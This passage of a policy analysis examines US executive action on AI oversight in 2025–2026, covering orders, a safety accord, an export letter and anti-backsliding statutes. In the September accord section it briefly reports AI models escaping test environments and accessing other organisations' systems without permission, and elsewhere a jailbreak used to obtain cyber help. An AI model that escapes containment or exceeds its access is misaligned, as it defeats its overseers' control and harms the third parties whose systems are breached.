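The first deadlines fell on 2 July. The rest, including those for the classified tests and the voluntary framework, fell on 1 August. A week after the first deadlines, the Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on money agencies already had, and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse in its next budget. It also said it was unclear which organisations would do technical work such as building the tests.

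On 5 June, Trump followed the order with a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. It directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI, and this help could include joint testing. The memorandum's broader purpose was to speed up the use of AI in national security and make the best frontier models widely available to national security staff.

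Outsiders can't easily judge how the NSA has used its new role. The order doesn't require the agency to publish its tests or name the models it designates, and the agency only has to share results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Section 4 directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit other crimes while doing so. The Justice Department followed up in November by setting up a task force to coordinate its AI cases.

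### The arguments over the June order

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden report in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that some commentators welcomed the order as a measured approach, while others feared it could lead to stricter regulation. A third group thought a voluntary scheme was too weak for the threat.

It is easy to argue from the order's text that it is too weak. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to reveal the risks. Non-participation may be less of a problem with the largest American companies. Levi and colleagues expect that a developer that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner. A developer with few government customers has much less reason to cooperate,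 and a foreign developer may have no reason at all.

But this informal pressure also troubles people who think the government already has too much influence over AI companies. heise online called developers "voluntold", meaning that someone else had volunteered them. Anthropic's experience gives that view some support. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the administration also required it to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That requirement goes well beyond anything in section 3, and a company that saw it imposed might not feel free to decline an NSA invitation.

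The review itself creates a security risk, because federal systems would become an attractive target for hackers if they held sensitive details of many companies' models alongside data on cyber threats. The order calls for confidentiality and protection against insiders but leaves the details to the framework.

Supporters of the order also have a good argument. The NSA knows things about foreign hacking that a private developer doesn't, and a voluntary review lets it apply that knowledge within months, without a new statute. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also runs voluntary tests of frontier models before release, although Levi and colleagues consider its role more firmly established than the American one. Developers can plan around a 30-day limit more easily than around an open-ended approval process.

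On balance, the June order tightened oversight, but only modestly. The government had lacked a procedure for testing dangerous models since the revocation, and the order gave it one, at least for hacking. The procedure's usefulness depends on what developers agree to, very little of which is public.

### The September accord

By September the concern covered the behaviour of AI models themselves as well as people misusing them. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

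On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

- Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
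- A separate internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord covers more than the June order, including biological and chemical risks and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Its controls apply from training onwards. An independent audit could also find problems that a company would prefer to overlook. But the accord adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

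The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description seems more accurate, because the companies had promised to set up controls and nobody outside them had yet checked any.

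### An order about a name

On the same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

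The order changes only the vocabulary. It gives "super intelligence" the existing statutory definition of AI, whereas most researchers use the term to mean a system that is smarter than humans. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress. A different definition might eventually change which systems other AI statutes cover.

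The companies signed the accord, which Trump posted online as one page of text and one page of signatures. The accord is easy to confuse with the order, and Stanciuc mistakenly describes the signatures as part of the order.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media. He wrote that it would coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead while protecting Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

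Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* lists the Force's four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report directly to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force also handles the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

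Two of the leaders had already used executive power in disputes over AI: Ferguson in the Rytr case and the FTC's proposal on state laws, and Michael against Anthropic. Their record doesn't suggest the Force will consistently favour either more regulation or less.

The Force was at work by mid-October. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This instruction creates no duty to report unless a statute backs it. The Defense Production Act could probably support a compulsory survey, as it did in January 2024, while its powers remain in effect.

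### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department formed its own Super Intelligence Task Force in early November. Dille reported that it coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as its main link to the Force. It will also absorb the unit that sues states over their AI laws, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same task force will therefore handle prosecutions for misusing AI and lawsuits against state AI laws, some of which are meant to prevent harm from AI.

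On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. These programmes are companies' systems for preventing and detecting crimes by their own staff. Prosecutors generally consider how good a programme is when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. The guidance could influence many more companies than the accord does because it applies to companies that only use AI as well as those that develop it.

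### What the law can enforce

None of these measures puts a new legally enforceable duty on AI developers. The June and September orders bind federal agencies, but the June order, like Biden's, includes a clause that prevents outsiders from suing to enforce it.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Whom it binds | What a developer risks by not cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on frontier models | 2 June | Federal agencies | No legal penalty, though it may lose government business |
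| Order on the name "super intelligence" | 29 September | Federal agencies | Nothing; it asks nothing of developers |
| Accord with six companies | 29 September | Nobody in law | Criticism for breaking a promise |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Officials who answer to the president | Political pressure |
| Justice Department task force | Early November | Officials within the department | Prosecution, if it breaks an existing law |
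| Guidance on compliance programmes | 3 December | Nobody outside the department | Possibly harsher treatment in a criminal case |

The Justice Department's task force comes closest to enforcement, but it applies laws Congress had already passed. The June order named three, covering identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. The hacking statute generally requires intentional access to a computer, so it fits a criminal who uses an AI agent to steal data much better than a developer whose model unexpectedly escapes from a test, the kind of incident that preceded the accord.

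The accord might become partly enforceable through the FTC. If a company told customers that it followed the four layers but didn't, the agency could accuse it of deception under section 5. But Ferguson would have to want to bring that case against a company that had just signed an agreement with the president.

State law offers a more direct way to enforce the accord. If a company wrote the accord's controls into the safety plan that California's law requires it to publish, the state could penalise it for not following them. New York could do the same from January 2027. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 resemble the accord's third layer. So state laws of the kind that Trump told officials to challenge in his December 2025 order may offer the best chance of enforcing his agreement with the AI companies.

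## Does the pacing argument assume that executive power will tighten oversight?

The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two AI models ten days after Trump signed the June 2026 order, which disclaimed any power to license such models. Officials had quickly loosened AI rules several times since January 2025, and this time they tightened control just as quickly.

### The export letter of 12 June

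On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

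The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had used one to get dangerous cyber help from Fable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies.

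Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without prior public comment, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the authority. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from any country. Inside the United States, export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the model's code or weights.

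The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but talks ended the ban before any court did. Anthropic restored access on 30 June, 18 days after the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Four days earlier, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had said that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval.

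### The cases compared

| Action | Direction | Days until first effect | Legal force | What checked it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI safety order, October 2023 | Tightened | 88, to a compulsory survey | Bound agencies, and companies through the Defense Production Act | The next president | Voluntary testing and most safeguards on agencies' own AI |
| Revocation of that order, January 2025 | Loosened | 0 | Complete | Nothing | No regular federal reporting by developers |
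| Suspension of the chip export rule, May 2025 | Loosened | 0 | A promise not to enforce | An objection from Congress's audit office, with little effect | A formal repeal and narrower controls |
| Cancellation of the Rytr order, December 2025 | Loosened | 0 | Complete, for one company | Nothing | The cancellation |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Loosened | 134, to a first court filing | Binds only federal officials | Limits on presidential power, and Commerce's unfinished list | Court cases, and bills that states shelved |
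| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, February 2026 | Aimed to loosen a company's own limits | 3, to the deadline | None, since nobody issued an order | Anthropic's refusal | Anthropic's exclusion from military systems, under another law |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | Tightened | 60, to the deadline for a review procedure | Voluntary for developers | Possibly the industry's objections | The voluntary review |
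| Export letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Tightened | 0 | A licence requirement, on doubtful authority | Talks with the company | A precedent |

Four of these actions took effect on the day officials took them. Three loosened controls and one tightened them, but all four stopped something: an order, the enforcement of a rule, a settlement or the sale of a product. The slower actions required somebody to produce something new, such as a survey, a legal argument or a set of tests.

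The table lists Commerce's export bureau twice, once for loosening oversight and once for tightening it. The bureau suspended the chip rule by press release and took two models offline by letter. The same statute made both actions hard to challenge.

Judges have ruled against the government in only one of these disputes, over the wider bans on Anthropic that followed the Pentagon's threat. Politics and a lack of legal authority did more than judges to limit the other actions.

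### What the premises leave open

The pacing argument is that the executive should act now because AI develops quickly, Congress acts slowly and the executive already has powers it can use. Those premises support loosening an outdated rule as much as they support tightening oversight.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst who favours light regulation, has made that case for years. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), he treats outdated rules as part of the pacing problem because lawmakers rarely revisit them. He calls this the "build-and-freeze model" and cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the government had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. The survey doesn't show how many of those rules needed updating, since a good rule may need no changes. Still, a president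 who accepted Thierer's point could use the pacing argument to justify loosening oversight, reasoning that an agency should stop enforcing a rule because it can do so immediately, while AI changes in months and Congress takes years to repeal anything.

People use the pacing argument to defend two different conclusions:

- The executive should take a particular measure now. This requires the measure to be a good one, and waiting for Congress to be worse.
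- The executive should have broad power to act on AI without waiting for Congress. This also requires future presidents to use the power well often enough to make up for the times they use it badly.

The 2024 advocates mostly defended the narrower conclusion, because they proposed particular tools. Someone can favour safety reports from AI developers without assuming anything about the next president, provided the reports are useful for as long as they continue.

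The broader conclusion applies when someone asks a court to read an old statute generously, because the court's reading will still apply after the president who wanted it leaves office. Biden's lawyers needed a broad reading of the Defense Production Act's information powers to collect safety reports. If a court had approved that reading, later presidents could have used it to ask companies for very different information.

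The pacing argument depends on how presidents will use their power only when someone cites the argument to defend that power. Even then, the argument assumes only that presidents will use the power well. People who want more oversight usually take that to mean tightening it, while Thierer often takes it to mean loosening it.

### A break-even calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that fast executive power brings a benefit B when a president uses it well and does harm H when a president uses it badly. If p is the chance of good use, the power is worth p × B − (1 − p) × H on average. That is above zero only when:

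p > H / (B + H)

If B and H are both 10, the chance of good use has to exceed 10/20, or one half. Suppose that tightening oversight by executive order achieves only half as much as it would if the measures took effect at once and lasted. This is plausible, because the minimum safeguards for agencies under Biden's order had been binding for only 50 of its 448 days when Trump revoked it. B then falls to 5, and the threshold rises to 10/15, or two thirds.

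| Situation | B | H | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad uses matter equally | 10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| Good uses achieve half as much | 5 | 10 | 2/3 |
| Courts or statutes prevent half the harm from bad uses | 10 | 5 | 1/3 |
| Courts or statutes halve both the benefit and the harm | 5 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Bad uses only undo earlier good ones | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrative. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. A check lowers the stakes without changing the threshold if it weakens good and bad uses equally, but it makes fast power easier to justify if it mainly weakens bad uses.

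For someone who considers loosening the good use, the threshold falls to one third, because a weak power to tighten limits the harm and leaves the benefit intact. If loosening is easier than tightening, fast executive power serves people who want fewer AI rules better than it serves people who want more.

Whether fast loosening does any harm is a separate dispute. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain little by dropping safety rules to win an AI race. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a lead won this way would soon disappear. Weaker oversight would also make cyberattacks and biological weapons harder to prevent. This is a good reason to put H above zero in general, but it doesn't establish that H was large when Trump revoked Biden's order, because the order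 had required only reports, and only from a few companies.

The calculation treats each use of power as either good or bad, though the same administration can do some of each within two weeks. It relies on averages, which are a poor guide if one bad decision could contribute to an irreversible disaster. It also compares using power quickly with doing nothing, when the real alternative might be a state law or a later act of Congress. Finally, nobody knows p, and two presidents since 2023 are far too few to estimate it from.

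### Is loosening easier than tightening?

Some of the best recent evidence on what an executive can build alone comes from North Carolina. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body, and on 49 policy documents from 19 states. The researchers asked whether a person could find out that a state agency had used AI in a decision about them, challenge the decision and have it corrected.

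The executive branch could create oversight teams and inventories of AI systems by itself, and it did. In September 2025, an executive order required each cabinet agency to set up an oversight team. Public enforcement and a right to sue required action by the state legislature, where two bills with enforcement provisions had been stuck in committee since spring 2025. The state's framework for agencies included a duty to notify people whom AI might affect, but made that duty unenforceable against the state. One council member said that the state's plan contains recommendations, while the budget contains mandates.

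Gaikwad and colleagues attribute this partly to capacity. An office can compile an inventory within its existing routines, but a complaints system needs new staff and legal authority. An order about an agency's own systems also faces fewer legal challenges than a statute that creates rights.

Gaikwad and colleagues found a similar pattern in federal policy. The federal government first required agencies to list their uses of AI in December 2020. In 2024 the Biden administration also required them to tell people about AI and let them opt out. The Trump administration removed those two requirements in April 2025 but kept the ones for inventories, human oversight and appeals. The researchers conclude that executive rules giving people some recourse are quick to make and easy to revoke, while statutes take longer to pass but are more durable. Statutes can still be delayed, however, and the European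 Union has postponed some of its AI Act's main duties until December 2027.

This evidence supports only half of the claim that loosening is easier. It shows that an executive acting alone struggles to create duties that people can enforce, but the researchers did not measure how quickly governors remove rules. They studied one state closely and read a single report from each of the others. They also looked at how governments use AI, not how governments regulate AI developers.

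The federal cases fit a slightly different generalisation, that officials can stop things faster than they can build them. Trump's revocation and the export letter both took effect within a day. But some attempts at loosening, such as Commerce's list of onerous state AI laws and the formal repeal of the chip rule, have been very slow because officials had to produce a document that would stand up in court. Loosening looks easier because it often means stopping something. Lasting oversight always has to be built, which puts people who want it at a disadvantage that people who only want to block a product don't face.

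Politics can add to the difficulty. The White House postponed its order on frontier models about three hours before the planned May signing, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, concluded that this administration's policy would go no further than voluntary cooperation. They also warned that, without an orderly process, officials would improvise under pressure once something alarming happened, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

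Trump signed a similar order a week after Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote, and the export letter followed ten days later. They were right about the overreach, though they had misjudged the ceiling. The episode suggests that blocking modest oversight doesn't protect companies from harsh oversight.

### Does a revocation cost anything?

Defenders of early executive action have a good reply to the objection that a successor can undo it. When a president revokes a predecessor's order, the law goes back to where Congress left it, so people who wanted oversight are no worse off than if the order had never existed, and they benefited from it while it lasted.

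Much of the reasoning for this reply comes from opponents of Biden's order. Thierer, writing in January 2025 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the revocation as a return to a "more sensible and constitutional footing", because Congress had never passed a comprehensive AI law authorising Biden's actions. If Thierer is right, Trump removed only what the executive had added. This is the last row of the table above, where H is zero and even a small chance of good use makes the power worthwhile.

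The reply is largely correct about Biden's order. The government got its survey of AI developers and a testing institute. Thierer predicted that the institute would be hard to remove because some people in Congress and industry wanted it, and it survived under a new name. Companies spent a little time on reporting requirements that came to nothing.

The chip rule fits the reply less well. Its suspension cast doubt on an older control from 2023, which left the law less clear than it was before Biden issued the rule. But the confusion came more from suspending the rule by press release than from reversing it.

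An executive order might also do lasting damage by making a statute seem unnecessary. Gaikwad and colleagues call a version of this risk "legitimacy before protection", in which legislators see inventories and a published plan, assume that somebody is dealing with AI, and put off writing enforceable rules. They say they haven't shown that this happens, and there is little sign of it in Washington. Congress passed no law on frontier models while Biden's order was in force or in the almost two years since its revocation, so the order probably wasn't the obstacle.

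### When somebody else made the rules

The reply fails when the executive acts against rules it did not make. California's legislature passed the state's frontier-model law without relying on any president's order, and Anthropic chose its own limits on military use. Removing such rules doesn't restore the position Congress left. Congress had left the states free to regulate AI, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to keep them free to do so.

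Some supporters of the revocation have trouble being consistent about executive power. In January 2025 Thierer objected that Biden had acted on AI where Congress had not. That December, R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* welcomed Trump's order against state laws, partly because Congress had failed to act. The institute saw the order as a stopgap and insisted that agencies should not expand their own powers without clear permission from Congress. That position is consistent with suing states, since any administration may ask a court to strike down a state law. The threat to withhold broadband money is much harder to defend on the same basis, because Congress never made that money depend on a state's AI laws.

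Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that after a year, the main attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a proposed framework and a draft agency statement, none of which is a statute. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to override these laws. The law seems to have protected statutes already enacted from the order.

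It protected bills much less well. Legislators in Virginia and Louisiana shelved several because they feared losing money, before any court could consider whether the threat was legal. A later president can restore Biden's revoked reporting requirement by signing an order, but can't pass Virginia's bill on chatbots and self-harm. Virginia's legislators can take it up again, so the harm may be a delay of a year or two.

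This does not mean Biden should have held back. Trump did not need Biden's example to sign the order against state laws, and declining to use a power does not stop the next president from using it. A president who is confident of acting well can mostly ignore the break-even calculation, apart from the risk of setting a precedent. The calculation matters more to legislators and judges, who decide how much power every president gets.

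Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows why advocates of pacing should be cautious about relying on executive power. In February, the Pentagon threatened the company for placing too many limits on what Claude could do for the military. In June, 108 days after that ultimatum, Commerce sent a letter that effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market because their safeguards were supposedly too weak. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Very few people would defend both demands, even if they thought one was reasonable, and officials made each within days or hours, without a published standard.

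Voluntary schemes can also give officials this sort of influence. Just Security points out that the June order disclaims licensing but creates much of what a licensing system would need, above all a government test for dangerous cyber capabilities. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approves of voluntary review in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but worries that it could give future administrations too much leverage over developers. The Foundation for American Innovation thought this had already happened by late June, when OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

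### The positions on direction

The case for early executive action is strongest when the aim is to gather information. If officials test a model and find that it can break into bank systems, a later president can end the testing but can't undo what the government has learned. Supporters can also cite Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about rules improvised under pressure. The case is weaker for lasting duties, because a later president who dislikes an executive order can revoke it.

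Critics of early regulation worry instead that governments will act too soon. A contributor to Lawfare argues that rapid change tempts governments to write premature rules, which then apply to technology nobody had in mind. The contributor's example is computing thresholds, which Biden's order used. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, thinks people misread the gap between law and technology, and borrows from finance the idea that waiting to decide can be valuable. On this view, lawmakers gain more by waiting when they know less and when a decision is harder to reverse.

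This argument works better against statutes than against executive orders. The Federation of American Scientists describes permanence as both a strength and a weakness of binding law, since an AI bill can be out of date before it leaves committee. A president can change an executive order quickly, which is an advantage if the order was a mistake and a defect if it was a good one.

Thierer's remedies rely more on Congress than on presidents. He once proposed that new technology rules expire after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renew them, according to Reason's *What Government Can Learn From Moore's Law*. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress either to override state AI laws or to pause new AI rules temporarily. The pause would also have covered certain new federal rules, restraining agencies as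 well as states.

He also accepts strict precautions where harm is, for instance, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. Much of his disagreement with the advocates of early action is therefore about facts. They believe that frontier models may soon pose such harms, if they don't already, whereas he thinks that most worries about new technology fall well short of that standard. Cyberattacks have strengthened the advocates' case. By June 2026, even the Trump administration considered some models dangerous enough to test before release.

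Thierer is right that somebody should remove rules that no longer work, such as the chip rule. But removing a rule quickly is an improvement only if somebody has checked that it isn't working. Trump gave no reasons related to AI when he revoked Biden's order.

A third group distrusts executive action in either direction. In *The End of the AI Binary*, a May essay for the Civitas Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that the president has no legal basis for requiring the government to vet AI models before release. He argues that Congress did not write the Defense Production Act for that purpose, and that its failure to pass an AI law "is not an invitation for a presidential response". A month after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department made two models subject to a licence.

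Frazier objects to officials claiming powers that Congress never gave them, but he doesn't oppose all executive action. He wants Congress to give the government's testing centre more money and staff, and later that month he and Rozenshtein criticised the White House for shelving its voluntary order. He also wants Congress to write any mandatory system itself, with expiry dates and regular reviews so that the rules don't stay focused on outdated threats.

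Frazier's position risks a dangerous model arriving before Congress acts. He notes that Congress has held dozens of hearings on AI since 2022, perhaps hundreds, and has so far chosen not to impose checks on releases. He could answer that officials already have ways to respond to a real emergency, including voluntary testing and the criminal law, and that the companies themselves withheld their most dangerous models that spring. That answer is more reassuring about the companies that cooperated than about one that refuses, which is the case the pacing argument was meant to address. Congress may get another chance soon, since Broadband Breakfast reports that a bipartisan bill on AI developers is awaiting the new Democratic House in January.

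## Statutes that let the executive tighten but not loosen

Trump could revoke Biden's AI order in a day because no statute stopped him. Congress can prevent this kind of reversal by giving an agency the power to make a standard stricter but not to weaken it. Under such a clause, which lawyers call an anti-backsliding provision, the agency can still tighten a rule quickly but needs a new act of Congress to loosen it. Energy and pollution laws have contained these clauses for decades.

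### The appliance efficiency law

The clearest example is 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), which covers household appliances. It bars the Secretary of Energy from issuing an amended standard that "increases the maximum allowable energy use" of a product or lowers its minimum efficiency. It also bars the Secretary from raising the limits on water use for showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals, as the environmental law blog Legal Planet (2025) explains.

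This kind of clause suits efficiency standards because efficiency is a single number, so anyone can tell whether a new standard is weaker. The law also limits how far the department can tighten, since a new standard must be technically feasible and economically justified and may not drive a useful type of product off the market. States lost most of their power to set their own standards in return for a federal standard that can't be weakened.

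### How a court applied it to air conditioners

A central air conditioner's seasonal energy efficiency ratio, or SEER, is the cooling it delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. In 1987 Congress required a SEER of 9.7 or 10, depending on the type of system. The Clinton administration developed a standard of 13, which the Energy Department published on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush took office, according to the trade magazine ENR. A unit rated 13 uses about 23% less electricity than one rated 10 for the same cooling.

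The department postponed the rule on 2 February and again in April. In May 2002 it replaced the standard with a SEER of 12, which would have saved about 17%. Environmental groups, consumer groups and several states sued.

The department argued that it could decide when the ban on weaker standards began to apply, and that until then it could lower any standard not yet in effect. The challengers replied in *Petitioners Brief NY v. Abraham* that the ban applied as soon as a standard appeared in the Federal Register. The Second Circuit ruled for them in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). Columbia Law School's case summary, *NRDC v. Abraham*, notes that the court thought the withdrawal would also have violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

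The date mattered because the department's reading would have let a new administration postpone any rule it disliked until it had written a weaker one. The clause would then have protected only rules that nobody wanted to change.

The department and the manufacturers threatened to appeal but decided not to, as BuildingGreen's *Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final* (2004) reported. Manufacturers had to meet the stricter standard from January 2006, the date set in the original rule.

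This protection is much stronger than the duty to give reasons. After losing the seat belt case, the agency could have tried again with a better explanation, but no explanation could have made the SEER 12 rule lawful.

But the ruling came 1,075 days after the first postponement. The delay did little harm because manufacturers had until 2006 to comply. AI developers would release several generations of models during a delay that long, so a similar clause for AI would need fast court review, or a rule that the stricter standard applies while the case continues.

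Administrations have also looked for ways around the clause. During Trump's first term, the department created a separate class for fast dishwashers, with no efficiency limit. In 2025 it argued that it could weaken a standard as long as it didn't go below the level in the original law. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) argues that this is unlawful. The air conditioner case supports that view, because the court struck down a SEER standard of 12 even though Congress had required only 10.

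### When strictness is not a single number

AI safety has no equivalent of SEER. An agency might replace a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations with a test of what a model can do, and experts could disagree about whether the new rule was weaker.

The Clean Air Act partly restricts the executive's power to loosen rules. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relaxes an air pollution limit, the act's anti-backsliding provision requires controls in places with dirty air to stay at least as strict. In 1997 the EPA replaced its one-hour limit on ozone with an eight-hour one. In a case about that change, the D.C. Circuit (2009) held that the EPA had arbitrarily eliminated a safeguard and violated the provision.

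An AI statute could similarly let an agency change how it identifies dangerous models while requiring every developer that already files safety reports to keep filing them. But judges would have to compare complicated packages of duties, which is harder than comparing two numbers such as 12 and 13.

### The Congressional Review Act

A statute can also stop an agency from tightening its rules. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. The resolution cannot be filibustered, so it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The agency then may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same form", or issue a new one that is substantially the same, unless a later statute authorises it.

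Presidents rarely sign resolutions against their own agencies' rules, so Congress mostly uses the Congressional Review Act just after a new president takes office. Congress cancelled 16 rules this way in 2017 and 2018. Most rules add duties, so the act's ban on reissuing cancelled rules usually favours less regulation. But the ban favours more regulation when the cancelled rule had loosened requirements. In 2021 Congress cancelled a Trump-era rule that had removed methane limits for oil and gas companies, which made it harder for a later EPA to remove them in the same way.

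The act makes it riskier for an outgoing administration to turn an executive order into a rule. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule for AI developers before Biden left, the rule would have been recent enough for the new Congress to cancel in 2025, and a later president would then have needed a new statute to bring it back. Because Commerce never finished the rule, a later president can propose it again.

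It is unclear how much an agency must change a cancelled rule before reissuing it. The Congressional Review Act doesn't define "substantially the same", and courts have mostly declined to review decisions made under the act. In 2017 Congress cancelled a rule that made oil and mining companies disclose payments to governments. The Securities and Exchange Commission issued a different version in 2020 because an older statute still required it to have such a rule.

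### Weaker devices

Congress has milder ways to make executive action harder to reverse. The table assumes that Congress had enacted each one before 2025, in a form that covered AI.

| Device | Trump's 2025 revocation | The campaign against state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on weaker standards | Protects the safeguards for agencies' own AI, but not the unfinished reporting rule | No effect, since it restricts only federal standards |
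| Minimum federal standard | Keeps a basic federal duty in force | Removes two of the arguments against state laws |
| Waiting period of 180 days | Delays the revocation until 19 July 2025 | Little effect, since the December order revoked nothing |
| Duty to give reasons | Probably a short delay | Requires officials to justify each law they attack |
| Expiry date | Could only have ended Biden's order sooner | Ends the December order unless the president renews it |

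A ban on weaker standards would probably have made it unlawful for the budget office to set the later deadline and shorter list of high-impact uses in its April 2025 memo to agencies.

A minimum federal standard, like the federal minimum wage, lets states set stricter rules. It would have protected states better than any other device in the table. If Congress had expressly allowed stricter state laws, the Justice Department could not have argued that federal law preempted them. It would also have lost any argument that they interfered too much with interstate commerce, because Congress can permit state laws that would otherwise do so. The department could still have claimed, as it did in Colorado, that a law violated equal protection, and the White House could still have put political pressure on legislators in Utah.

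Requiring the executive to wait or give reasons before loosening a rule mainly delays the change. Three days after the revocation, Trump gave some reasons for changing AI policy, so he could presumably have met a duty to explain the revocation within days. Judges might not have examined his explanation closely. When the Supreme Court upheld his travel restrictions, it gave little scrutiny to the findings that the immigration statute required him to make.

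Expiry dates help whoever gains when Congress does nothing. Oversight loosens when a duty on developers expires, and states regain their power when a ban on state laws expires.

### Objections to one-way statutes

A fair objection to a ban on weakening rules is that it also preserves bad ones. If such a ban had covered the AI diffusion rule, friendly countries might have been subject to a badly designed licensing system until Congress repealed it. A ban suits appliance standards better because technology tends to make efficiency cheaper, so a standard that was once reasonable usually remains so. AI rules become outdated less predictably, because a fixed threshold can catch harmless models as computing gets cheaper and miss dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient.

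Congress could reduce this problem by protecting the basic duty, such as reporting safety tests, while letting the agency raise or lower thresholds if it gives reasons. Fixing some mistakes would still require a new statute.

The second difficulty is that Congress has to act first, and the pacing argument favors executive action precisely because Congress is slow. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. But Congress has to pass such a statute only once. The Energy Department used the appliance law to issue a much stricter standard 14 years after Congress set the original. Advocates of fast executive action therefore have a reason to want such a statute even if it takes a long time to pass, particularly since lasting oversight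 is harder to build than to stop.

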